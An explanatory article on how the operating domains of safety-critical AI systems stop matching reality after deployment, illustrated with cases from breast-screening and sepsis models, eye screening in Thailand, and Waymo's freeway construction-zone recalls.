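# How operating domains shift after deployment and who is responsible for redefining them

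## What an operating domain is and how it stops being true

An operating domain is the set of conditions in which a system's maker intends it to work. For a driverless car, these are roads, speeds and weather; for a program that reads medical images, they are kinds of patient, scanner and clinic. No maker can test a safety-critical system against everything it might meet, so regulators approve it for a stated domain and expect people to use it only within that domain. After release, streets and patients change, the maker updates the product, and situations arise that nobody thought to include. Someone then has to notice that the stated domain no longer matches the system or its conditions of use, and someone has to redefine it.

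### How makers write the domain down

Road engineers call the written statement the operational design domain, or ODD. *J3016* (2021), the standard vocabulary for automated driving from the engineering society SAE International, defines it as the conditions under which a driving system, or one of its features, is "specifically designed to function". These include limits on place, weather and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. One example is a vehicle designed to work only inside a particular military base, in daylight, at up to 25 mph. An ODD describes a system, so the same stretch of road can lie inside one system's ODD and outside another's. In the SAE examples, the ODD of one motorway feature excludes roads under construction, while that of a driverless vehicle includes unannounced construction, which it handles by getting a new path from a remote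 helper.

ODDs in commercial service can be very wide. Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) sets out the conditions that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) last approved, in November 2025, for the company's driverless vehicles. They cover every type of road open to ride-hailing, every speed limit, all hours, and all rain and fog. The statement rules out driverless operation only when snow or ice has built up widely on the roadway, and a map sets the geographic limits. It does not mention road works or school buses. Other companies have accepted far tighter terms. In May 2025, the DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Testing Permit Holders* listed WeRide as permitted to drive only during the day in San Jose and Santa Clara, at up to 50 mph and in no worse than light rain.

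*Road Vehicles* (ISO 34503, 2023) gives makers a common format for describing operating domains. It sorts conditions into scenery (roads, junctions, signs), environment (weather, light, data connections) and moving elements such as traffic, and it calls for measurable boundaries. A maker whose car can handle only light rain should therefore write "under 2.5 mm an hour". Conditions can depend on each other, so a car may be allowed 70 km/h on a dry road but 40 km/h in rain. A boundary can also include a duration, such as two minutes of heavy rain.

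For medical devices, the corresponding statement is the intended use, or "intended purpose" in EU law. It describes what the maker says the device is for, on whom it should be used and in what setting. Under the EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices, the intended purpose is established by the label, the instructions, the sales material and the maker's own clinical evaluation. A realistic statement might be "software that flags a suspected collapsed lung on frontal chest X-rays of adults, so that a radiologist opens those images first." This excludes children and CT scans. It also excludes use in a hospital that sends unflagged patients home before a radiologist has looked at their X-rays, although the software would run just as well there.

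Both kinds of statement limit what the maker tests, what the regulator approves and what users are told. Under the ISO standard, developers must derive test scenarios from the ODD, and should test inside it, across its boundary and beyond it. The standard also treats the ODD as an essential part of the safety case, the structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, and as the first step in telling users what the system can and cannot do. If a condition is missing from the statement, it is probably missing from the test plan too, the regulator has no entry to question, and users get no warning.

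### What is written, what is met and what is safe

Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, separates two ideas that standards often run together. The operational domain is everything the surroundings might present. The ODD is the part of it for which engineers designed one particular vehicle. Suppose *n* attributes describe the surroundings, and attribute *i* can take any value in a set Vᵢ. The operational domain is then every possible combination:

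OD = V₁ × V₂ × … × Vₙ

If an operational domain has two attributes, road type (motorway, regional or rural) and whether pedestrians are present, it contains six combinations. A specification is a finite list of statements about these attributes, and the operational design domain (ODD) is the set of combinations that make every statement true. The specification "motorways only, no pedestrians" allows only one of the six combinations. To monitor the ODD, the vehicle measures the current values of the attributes around it, which Shakeri calls the current operational domain, and checks them against the specification.

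A simpler notation is enough for most purposes. Let D be the set of conditions written down, A(t) the conditions the system meets at time *t*, and S the conditions in which it is in fact safe. D matches Shakeri's ODD. A(t) is close to the current operational domain, but it also includes conditions that no sensor measures. S is an addition, needed because SAE International and Shakeri both define the ODD by what engineers designed the system to do, and a design intention can be mistaken. The safety case therefore has to include an argument that D lies wholly within S.

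"Safe" has to allow for some errors, so S is better understood as the conditions in which failures stay below an agreed rate. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026), a technical report from a Berlin software-testing company, points out that a learned classifier will always get some inputs wrong and that engineers cannot fix these errors one by one like ordinary bugs.

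At any moment A(t) is inside or outside D, and inside or outside S, which gives four cases. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) measured something close to all four for a model that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that it had not seen in training. They counted an image as inside the ODD if the aircraft's position and tilt fell within a defined landing cone, and counted the model as wrong if it missed the runway, located it too imprecisely or reported one that was not there.

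| Conditions met | Consequence | Share of runway images |
|---|---|---|
| Inside D, safe | Normal service | 63.9% |
| Inside D, unsafe | The system fails where everyone expects it to work | 15.6% |
| Outside D, safe | The system holds back without need | 15.9% |
| Outside D, unsafe | The restriction prevents harm | 4.6% |

The model erred on about 20% of the images inside the cone and about 22% of those outside it, and more than three quarters of all its errors fell inside. The boundary was precise and easy to check, but it was a poor guide to where the model would fail. This is partly because the full ODD also required daylight and clear weather, which the image records could not confirm, and because a badly placed box in an image is much less serious than a crash. Even so, measuring D well does not guarantee that it resembles S.

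Excluding safe conditions from D does no direct harm, but it reduces service and is the usual reason a maker asks a regulator for a wider domain. Most of the danger comes from conditions that are inside D but outside S, the set of safe conditions.

### Three causes of failure

A system can end up there because the world changed. The product and the statement stay the same while A(t) changes, for example when a city redesigns its junctions or a hospital begins to admit older patients. If the new conditions fall outside D, a check against the written domain can in principle catch them. If they fall inside D but outside S, that check will miss them. A change in the world can also shrink S directly, as when a new traffic rule makes a previously correct manoeuvre illegal.

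The product can also change. A software update or a new camera creates a system with its own S, and evidence about the old system applies only as far as someone can show that it does. Shakeri treats the ODD as a property of one specific vehicle system, so the ODD changes whenever the sensors or design do. Commercial expansion is another such change, since it enlarges D. The approval that Waymo received in November 2025 added San Diego, Sacramento and other parts of California, and it let the company deploy a second vehicle, the Ojai. The descriptions of roads, speeds and weather stayed the same as in March 2025 and now apply to both vehicles. That may well be justified, since Waymo says it completes a thorough validation before driverless operation begins in any new area, but identical wording is no evidence that the two vehicles have the same S. Regulators have begun to address such changes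 in law. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) requires a process for assessing planned ODD changes while automated valet parking is in operation.

In the remaining case, nothing changed, and the definition was wrong or incomplete from the start. Shakeri describes a "permissive assumption", under which a specification that doesn't mention an attribute allows all of its values. If smoke, present or absent, is added to the six combinations above, the operational domain has twelve members. "Motorways only, no pedestrians" admits two of them, including one with smoke, even though nobody decided that the car could drive through it. Similarly, under the ISO standard, once a maker names a zone, everything in it belongs to the ODD unless the maker explicitly excludes it. The standard also calls for fallback manoeuvres, on the grounds that in practice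 no ODD will cover every attribute or occurrence of the place where a vehicle is to run.

The failure may look the same whatever the cause, but the repair differs. A car that hits a barrier at a road works site might have met a new kind of barrier, might be running software released last week, or might have a domain definition that never covered barriers, so that no evidence about them was gathered. If the world changed, the original evidence was sound for its time and needs renewing. If the product changed, the evidence describes a different product. If the definition never covered barriers, somebody has to produce the evidence for the first time and should probably check what else the definition omits.

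### Distribution shift

Statisticians describe these changes in terms of data. The input to a model, such as an image, is *x*, and the correct answer is *y*. P(x) is how often each input occurs, P(y) is how often each answer is correct, and P(y|x) is how likely an answer is to be correct for a given input. Distribution shift is any difference between the data the maker used to build or test the model and the data the model now receives. Drift is shift that develops over time after release. A definition of the operating domain that omits a condition can lead to shift on the first day of service, without any drift.

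In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes while the relationship between inputs and correct answers, P(y|x), stays the same. Dario and colleagues produced it artificially by adding fog to their runway images. The fog didn't change the runway's position, but the share of images with errors rose from 20% to 24% in light fog and 29% in heavy fog. Changes to the product can also cause covariate shift. A new camera, for example, changes P(x) even if the weather stays the same.

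In prevalence shift, also called label shift, P(y) changes while each class of case looks as it did before. Wiesbrock gives a deliberately simple example, a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. If *d* is the share of dogs among the pictures, its overall accuracy is

0.95(1 − d) + 0.85d = 0.95 − 0.10d

A tester who uses 100 dog pictures and 900 cat pictures reports 94% accuracy, while one who uses 900 dog pictures and 100 cat pictures reports 86%. Neither tester made a mistake, and every picture was inside the domain. At the ratio Wiesbrock gives for Germany, three dogs to four cats, the accuracy is 90.7%.

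In medicine the effect on alarms can be much larger. Suppose a tool catches 90% of people with a disease and correctly clears 90% of those without it. In a clinic where one patient in ten has the disease, half of the tool's alarms are true. In a clinic where one in a hundred has it, only about one alarm in twelve is true. P(y|x) changes here as well, since the same suspicious image is now more likely to come from a healthy person, but it changes only because the mix of patients has changed.

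Concept shift is a change in P(y|x) that the mix of cases does not explain, so the same input now has a different correct answer. In 2017, American heart specialists lowered their threshold for high blood pressure from 140/90 to 130/80, which meant that a patient at 135/85 now had high blood pressure. A model trained on the old labels would still classify that patient as below the threshold, and nothing in its inputs would look unusual.

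### Why a list is not enough

A list of road types or patient groups describes what may occur but not how often. Wiesbrock regards this as the central defect of existing ODD descriptions, since a promise of 99.9% accuracy is meaningless without a stated mix of cases. He proposes attaching probabilities to the list. Experts estimate how common each condition is on its own and describe how conditions depend on one another (for instance, it is warmer in summer than in winter), and an algorithm computes a joint distribution that fits both. Testers can draw representative cases from this distribution or re-weight old test results to a new mix. He demonstrates the modelling on automatic train operation. The approach requires someone to know the frequencies, which is hard for rare conditions, and those are often the ones that matter for safety.

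A learned model also responds to features that nobody listed. People describe domains in terms such as "motorway" or "adult", but the model receives pixels. The ODD in the runway study covered markings, position, visibility, daylight and weather, but not sensor noise. When Dario and colleagues added increasing noise to the images, the share with errors rose from 20% to 32%, 60% and then 82%, although the aircraft never left the landing cone. They also note that engineers often turn to machine learning because they cannot fully specify the operating conditions. If so, it is unrealistic to expect them to specify completely where the resulting model will work.

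Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, start from the other end and derive the domain from records of operation. Each recorded condition becomes a point in a space whose dimensions are measured quantities such as altitude and speed. The method places a smooth bump over every point, with height 1 at the point and falling towards 0 with distance. If αᵢ(x) is the height of bump *i* at condition *x*, the combined score is

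α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x))(1 − α₂(x)) … (1 − α_N(x))

which is high wherever at least one recorded point is close. A condition belongs to the domain if its score passes a threshold, and records held back for the purpose fix that threshold, so that the domain wrongly excludes no more than a chosen share of similar future conditions. Where engineers know that a condition lies outside the domain, the method narrows the nearby bumps until the score there is low enough.

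They tested the method on two parts of a collision-avoidance system for aircraft: the vertical part, with about 622,000 recorded states, and the horizontal part, with about 386,000. The true domain of each was known, so they could check the results. More than 99% of the test conditions that the method admitted were inside the true domain. But with the threshold set to exclude 10% of conditions like those on record, it recognised only 59% of the test conditions inside the true vertical domain and 46% of those inside the horizontal one, because the aircraft in the records had never visited large parts of either. In another test, they cut a region out of the vertical domain. The simplest alternative method, which draws an outer envelope round all the points, wrongly admitted 55% of test conditions from that region. The new method admitted 4%, and about 0.5% once it had points from the region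 as counter-examples.

The method estimates where A(t) has been. That closes much of the gap between the written domain and actual conditions, and it can pick up combinations that an expert would not think to list. It does much less to close the gap between D and S. Christensen and colleagues say their domain shows where data are dense, not what is safe, so it includes dangerous conditions that appear in the records and excludes safe ones that never occurred. They have not tested the method under distribution shift. The method also removes repeated observations before it draws the boundary, so the domain's shape does not reflect the frequencies that Wiesbrock wants. Someone still has to choose the dimensions. If the records hold altitude and speed but nothing about the state of the camera, the derived domain will miss a blurred lens, just as a handwritten list can. Christensen and colleagues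 offer the method as a supplement to expert definitions and as one piece of evidence within a wider safety case.

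## New scanners, new patients and new clinical practice: cases from medicine

In breast screening in north-east Scotland, nobody had thought to list the version of the X-ray machines' software as an operating condition.

### New equipment in breast screening

Researchers in Aberdeen tested Mia, a commercial AI that reads mammograms, on past images from the regional screening service. Mia scores each woman's images from 0 to 1 and recommends recalling her for further tests if the score is at or above a fixed threshold. Its maker, Kheiron Medical Technologies, had calibrated it on several makes of machine, including an older Hologic model, but the service's five machines were a newer Hologic model. At the usual threshold of 0.1117, Mia would have recalled 48.3% of the women across 45,444 screenings, while the service itself recalled about 5%. That threshold had been assumed to work on the newer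 model too.

The company used a separate set of local images to choose a new threshold, 0.2938. When the researchers plotted Mia's recalls month by month, they saw a jump on four of the five machines, each at a different date. The image files showed that every jump coincided with an upgrade of that machine's own software from version 1.7 to version 1.8. Mia's monthly recall rate was 8% to 13% under the old version and 24% to 39% under the new one. Mia itself had not changed, and the human first readers performed no worse. The staggered dates make the upgrade a convincing cause, because a change in the women attending would probably have affected all the machines at once.

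Separate thresholds for the two software versions, 0.2712 and 0.4319, reduced the overall recall rate to 13.0%. Compared with the original threshold, about 16,000 fewer women would have been recalled, but Mia would have missed 21 more of the 303 cancers that the service had found. It would still have detected 277 of them, compared with 261 for the first reader, a difference that could be due to chance. But the 13% recall rate is well above the 9% that the UK accepts from a service in which two people read each mammogram. No patient was harmed, because Mia was analysing old images.

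Two of the three causes of failure apply here. The original threshold was wrong for these machines from the start because nobody had tested it on them, and the upgrade was a change in the world. The clinic owned the scanner and another company supplied its software, so Mia's input changed without any action by Mia's maker. In a driverless car, by contrast, the camera is part of the product, and the car's maker decides when to update it. If the domain had been defined as "mammograms from Hologic machines", every image would have passed a check against it, both before and after the upgrade.

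The conditions for this to happen again are common. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* covered 498 machines, most of those in the UK screening programme, and found that image processing, dose levels and components vary between machines and that software versions change over time. The audit did not measure AI performance, so it is unclear how many of these differences would affect it.

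A larger study in the National Health Service (NHS) found a similar problem with a different product. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, first tested Google's mammography AI on the images of 115,973 women, most of them screened in 2015 and 2016. The AI caught 54% of the cancers found within 39 months of screening, and the first human reader caught 44%. In the winter of 2023–24, the team connected the AI to two London screening services with 12 sites. It ran silently, scoring new mammograms without anyone using the scores in patients' care.

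The team had set each service's threshold from its older data. After about two weeks, the AI's recall rates at the two services were 11.3% and 12.3%, while the first readers were recalling 3.8% and 5.3%. The team wanted the AI to stay within two percentage points of the readers, so they raised the thresholds. At one service the AI's rate fell to 6.7%, exactly two points above the readers. At the other it fell only to 10%, still more than five points above them.

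The AI could still tell cancers from normal cases. Its AUROC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen case with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen case without it, was 0.98 in both the old and the new data. The scores had shifted relative to the threshold, so resetting the threshold could fix much of the problem without retraining the model.

Kelly and colleagues attribute the shift partly to the arrival of the Selenia Dimensions, the same Hologic model as in Aberdeen. A difference between scanners was already visible in the older images, where the AI recalled 10.9% of cases from that machine and 6.3% from its predecessor. They also found that human readers had become more selective and that the mix of cases had changed, so it is uncertain how much of the shift the new scanner caused. Whatever the cause, conditions had changed in the eight years between the tuning data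 and the trial, so the evidence was already out of date when the trial began.

### A new setting: eye screening in Thailand

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can cause blindness if it isn't caught early. Thailand has around 4.5 million people with diabetes and only about 200 retina specialists, and its health ministry aims to screen 60% of those patients every year, according to Fudzilla, a technology news site. A deep-learning model that grades photographs of the retina seemed likely to help. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* had tested one on 25,326 images from Thailand's screening programme, so the patients and the country matched the intended use. However, the test used only "gradable" images, meaning ones clear enough to assess, while a clinic has to deal with every photograph its nurses take, including unclear ones.

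Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed the system at eleven Thai clinics and interviewed the nurses who used it. They found that several social and environmental factors affected how well the model performed and how the nurses worked. According to Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, the fieldwork took place in the provinces of Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai as part of a partnership with the health ministry.

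The main cause in this case was the third, a definition that was incomplete from the start. The problem appeared without the clinics deteriorating or the model changing. The earlier evidence concerned good photographs, but the model had to work in a room with a nurse, a camera and a queue of patients. Researchers noticed the difference by visiting the clinics, and further testing on the same images could not have revealed it.

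In *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues later followed patients in the national programme while the system graded their images on the spot. When the system reported disease, it was right 79.2% of the time, compared with 75.6% for retina specialists who reread the images. When it reported no disease, it was right 95.5% of the time, compared with 92.4% for the specialists. They concluded that the system could perform about as well as specialists in community screening, but that large programmes in poorer countries must take local conditions and workflows into account. This in effect makes the clinic's conditions and workflows part of the operating domain.

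### Changed patients: sepsis alerts during COVID-19

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records, released a model that scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model depended on relationships in past records, such as the one between fever and bacterial infection, and COVID-19 changed those relationships.

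Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted alerts before and after each hospital's health system saw its first COVID-19 case. From three weeks before that case to three weeks after it, the total number of patients in the 24 hospitals fell from 10,159 to 6,634, while daily alerts rose from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients setting off an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

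Some of the rise in that share would be expected from a working model, because hospitals had cancelled planned operations and the remaining patients were sicker on average. But removing healthier patients cannot by itself increase the total number of alerts, which rose by 43%. Wong, Cao and colleagues did not measure how many alerts were correct. They point out that even correct alerts might have been of limited use, because hospitals had built their sepsis routines around bacterial infection.

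Nurses at the University of Michigan complained of too many sepsis alerts, and the hospital turned the alerts off in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) explain the decision in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, and one of them chairs the hospital committee that made it. They call the alerts spurious and say that the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. This is concept shift, because the same temperature now indicated a different illness. The alert counts confirm the nurses' complaint, but the claim that the alerts were spurious rests on the committee's judgement.

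The world had changed without any change to the product or its intended use. The new patients were still adults in hospital, so checking patient type or ward would probably not have revealed a problem.

The model also had faults that predated COVID-19. Several outside evaluations found that the first version was poor at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without it. It also did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. One suspected flaw was its use of antibiotics as an input. A doctor who prescribes them usually suspects an infection already, so a warning based on the prescription arrives late. Switching the alerts back on after the first wave would not have fixed these faults.

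In 2022, Epic released a second version, which uses a different kind of model and can be tuned by each hospital on its own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems, while the old version ran silently in the background. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 for the new version and from 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one, and the new version did better at every site. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 organisations were still using the original.

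The second version also has an explicit limit on its domain. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available yet, because those scores vary too much. At Michigan, 30% of the patients with sepsis already met the sepsis criteria within that window, so the model offered no reliable warning for them. At Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, the figure was about 10%. The share of sepsis patients affected by this exclusion depends partly on how quickly the local laboratory works.

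An Epic spokesperson told the journalist Anuja Vaidya that the company already recommends local validation and customisation to its customers. That is sensible advice, but it means a hospital cannot take another hospital's results as evidence about its own copy.

### The same model at a different prevalence

As with the two clinics described earlier, the same model's alarms are less reliable where the disease is rarer. To calculate by how much, let *s* be the model's sensitivity, the share of ill patients who set off an alarm, and *c* its specificity, the share of other patients who don't. If *p* is the prevalence of the disease, the share of alarms that are correct is

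sp / (sp + (1 − c)(1 − p))

If a model with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity is used on 1,000 patients, 10% of whom have the disease, it would correctly flag 80 of the 100 ill patients and wrongly flag 90 of the other 900. About 47% of its 170 alarms would be correct. If the prevalence fell to 2%, it would correctly flag 16 of the 20 ill patients and wrongly flag 98 of the other 980, so only about 14% of its 114 alarms would be correct. Staff would see fewer alarms, but a much larger share would be false, even though the model is unchanged.

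To return to 47% at the lower prevalence without missing more patients, the model's specificity would have to rise from 90% to about 98.2%. A hospital can raise specificity by raising the threshold, but the model will then detect fewer of the patients who are ill. A move from a specialist clinic to general screening can easily change prevalence this much. If the patients change after release, the cause is a change in the world, but if the maker assumed from the start that clinic results would apply to screening, the cause is a faulty definition.

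Real alarms can be about as unreliable as those in the second case. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* examined 31,951 hospital stays, of which 3.3% involved sepsis. The model had a sensitivity of 62% and a specificity of 87.6%, but only 14.5% of its alerts were correct. With the same sensitivity and specificity at a prevalence of 10%, about 36% would have been correct.

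The formula holds sensitivity and specificity fixed, however, and changes in patients often alter those too. Wong, Currey and colleagues set the threshold in each health system so that the revised Epic model caught 60% of sepsis cases, which makes the comparison easy to see:

| Health system | Prevalence of sepsis | Score needed for an alarm | Specificity | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
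| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 29 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 37 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 1.8% | 35 | 96% | 20% |

Michigan's alarms were less reliable than MetroHealth's because the model wrongly flagged 17% of Michigan's patients without sepsis and only 4% of MetroHealth's. Sepsis was more than twice as common at Michigan, which alone would have made its alarms more reliable. Wong, Currey and colleagues suggest that large referral hospitals have more complex patients and more sepsis that begins after admission, which is harder to predict. A hospital that adjusted another hospital's figures only for prevalence could therefore be wrong about which hospital's alarms are more reliable.

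### Changes in clinical practice

Doctors also change what they measure and how they treat, even when the patients stay the same. Finlayson and colleagues mention statins, which lower cholesterol and caused models of heart risk to misjudge patients, and surgeons' ink marks on skin, which affect models that classify lesions.

Changes in test ordering can also degrade a model's performance. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) used the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals to simulate deploying a model that predicts death in hospital within two weeks. At one hospital, doctors had begun to order two blood tests less often, BNP (for signs of heart strain) and D-dimer (for signs of clotting). The team's software detected both changes in the model's input, and the AUROC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12.

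Two other hospitals replaced their troponin test for heart damage with a more sensitive one. Finlayson and colleagues list this replacement as an example of a change that can make a model less accurate, but in Toronto the software detected no shift. Which changes in practice will matter is hard to tell in advance. Retraining after every new test would respond to some harmless changes and still overlook a fall in the number of orders. This was a simulation on past records, so no clinician acted on the worse predictions. In live use, the predictions would worsen for the same reason, a change in the world that involves neither a new kind of patient nor a new product.

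Sometimes the definition of the outcome is disputed. Three official definitions of sepsis are in use in the United States, for research, for hospital quality reporting and for public health statistics. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the revised Epic model silently on 198,494 hospital visits at Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts and evaluated the same scores against all three. Sepsis was present in 2.9% of visits under the research definition, 1.2% under the quality-reporting definition and 2.0% under the public health definition, and the AUROC was 0.89, 0.94 and 0.85 respectively. Switching definitions would therefore raise or lower the model's measured performance without any change in a hospital's patients, so the intended use needs to include the definition of the disease. Dutta and colleagues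 found no drift within their study period of less than six months, so performance can remain stable for a time.

### When treatment changes the data

A successful model changes the data that people later use to judge it. For example, if a model flags a patient as likely to deteriorate and a doctor treats the patient, who then recovers, the warning looks like a false alarm in the records.

The earlier example with 10% prevalence shows the size of the effect. Without treatment, 100 of the 1,000 patients would deteriorate, and the model flags 80 of them along with 90 others. Suppose doctors treat everyone flagged, and treatment saves half of the 80. Only 60 patients now deteriorate, 40 of whom had an alarm. An auditor comparing alarms with outcomes would calculate a sensitivity of 67% (40 out of 60) instead of the true 80%, and only 24% of alarms (40 out of 170) would appear correct instead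 of the true 47%. More effective treatment would make the model look even worse.

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, measured this in simulations where the model's real accuracy never changed. When alerts raised the share of patients treated by 16 percentage points, the recorded sensitivity was off by about 40% of its true value and the recorded share of correct alarms by about 65%. A hospital that trusted these figures might retrain or abandon a model that was saving lives. Retraining would be especially risky because the model would learn from data that recorded patients in real danger as safe.

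One solution is to hide the model's output for randomly chosen patients and measure its accuracy on them. This gives an unbiased estimate, but withholding warnings is hard to justify once doctors rely on them. Patients' overall outcomes are a poor substitute because they can improve or worsen for reasons unrelated to the model, and even a good model won't improve them if no effective treatment exists.

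Ansari and colleagues instead estimate how many bad outcomes the alerts prevented and add them back. Let *d* be the share of all patients who had the outcome, *m* the share who had it without an alarm, and *e* the share whom the model's alarms saved from it. Then

true sensitivity = 1 − m / (d + e)

In the example, *d* is 0.06, *m* is 0.02 and *e* is 0.04, which gives 0.80 again. The records supply *d* and *m*. To find *e*, the analyst needs to know how often patients received the treatment before and after the model was introduced, and how much the treatment reduced their risk. In simulations, the corrected figures closely followed the true ones.

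In a real hospital, *e* is hard to estimate because doctors choose whom to treat for reasons that the records may not contain, and no test can prove that the analyst has allowed for all of them. The method also assumes that the model influences care only through its alarms and that each patient gets a single prediction, so it does not yet fit a sepsis model that issues a new score every 15 minutes.

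Treatment decisions can also make a model look right. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives an illustrative case of a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. A model predicts a 9% chance of survival, and the hospital does not offer an artificial lung to anyone below 10%. The patient dies without it, which appears to confirm the prediction. When the maker retrains the model on such deaths, its estimates for similar patients fall further. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* analyses this problem mathematically and finds that a model can stay accurate after release while its use harms patients. If a model gets worse at separating high-risk from low-risk patients, that may even be a sign that its use is helping patients.

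In both directions, the product itself has changed the world. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* makes the related point that a model is developed before anyone acts on its predictions, so using it can make those predictions wrong.

The evaluation of the revised sepsis model had the same problem. Its definition of sepsis required doctors to have ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert might prompt those orders, and the patient would then count as a sepsis case that the model had correctly predicted. Wong, Currey and colleagues consider a large effect unlikely, because the recorded rate of sepsis did not change after the new version arrived and the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old one. Ideally, both versions would have run silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care and could not turn them off.

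## Road works, school buses and freeways: cases from driverless cars

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, develops the driving system, owns the cars and chooses where they go, whereas a hospital that uses a diagnostic model usually controls neither the model nor the scanner's software. After an incident, Waymo can change the software, narrow the domain or do both, sometimes on the same day. It must also report safety defects to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) as recalls, even if the repair is only a software update. These filings give more reliable dates and counts than the press accounts, which sometimes disagree.

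### Closed lanes on freeways

Waymo's cars had driven on California freeways for years before the company offered freeway rides to the public in November 2025, according to a Waymo spokesperson cited in Paoletto (2026), *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Fox News reported that the rides began in the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix and Los Angeles, and Waymo later added Miami and Austin.

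Waymo's cars then had trouble with road works. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which contains Waymo's own account, lists one event in Phoenix on 11 April 2026 and five more on 19 April. In each, a car drove past ramp-closure signs and entered a planned construction zone. An internal Waymo committee restricted freeway driving until the company had improved the cars' awareness of closures and their response to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane and into active construction lanes. The Washington Times (2026) quotes a passenger as saying that the car "started freaking out" as it approached a merge.

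Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, and on 8 June it decided to recall all 3,871 vehicles that could drive on freeways without a driver. It gave two possible causes, which could occur together. The system sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone, and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. The new software improved recognition, gave construction zones more priority and slowed the car when it detected that the car might be in one. Waymo also improved its advance information about planned roadworks and gave its remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered a construction zone.

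Waymo began installing the update on 16 June, started returning cars to freeways on 25 June and finished the installation by 29 June. The version of the report that NHTSA received on 17 June described the remedy only in general terms. Waymo supplied the details on 2 July, a week after freeway driving resumed.

The cars were entering closed lanes again by October. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight such incidents between 1 October and 6 November, based on the later recall documents. On 5 November, three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, on Interstate 280, a car tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles that were running a traffic break, in which police cars hold back all the traffic behind them. It briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police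 blocked that as well.

Waymo released another update on 6 November, intended to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. Three days later, three more cars entered freeway lanes closed off with cones, according to the recall notice quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026).

On 11 November, California's vehicle regulator, the DMV, added a restriction to Waymo's permit that bars driverless operation and testing on every freeway in the state. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reported that a department spokesperson called the freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety" because Waymo's vehicles had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. The spokesperson told KQED, in *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, that the November incidents came after the restrictions and corrective actions that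 followed the 18 May incidents. Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

The order applied only in California, but by the time it became public on 17 November, Waymo had suspended driverless freeway rides in its other markets too. It kept testing on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel, and its service on ordinary streets continued. To return to California's freeways, Waymo must show the DMV that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The DMV has not set a timetable.

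Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November. One concerns closed freeway lanes and covers 4,488 vehicles, and its interim remedy is to remove all freeway driving. The company was still developing a permanent remedy when it announced the recalls, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The other recall concerns junctions where police or emergency workers direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked the officer from view. Waymo finished the software update for this problem on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

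### Why the cars kept entering closed lanes

Freeways have always had road works, so any car that drives on enough freeways will encounter them. Although each closure changes the road overnight, changes in freeway conditions over time explain little here.

However, Waymo had widened its service by opening freeways to passengers in several cities, which presumably brought its driverless cars to many more road works. The weakness may well be older than the public service, because the June recall covers driving systems produced from 17 March 2022 onwards and does not identify any particular software release as the cause. The June recall covered only Waymo's fifth-generation system, whereas the November recall also includes the newer sixth-generation system.

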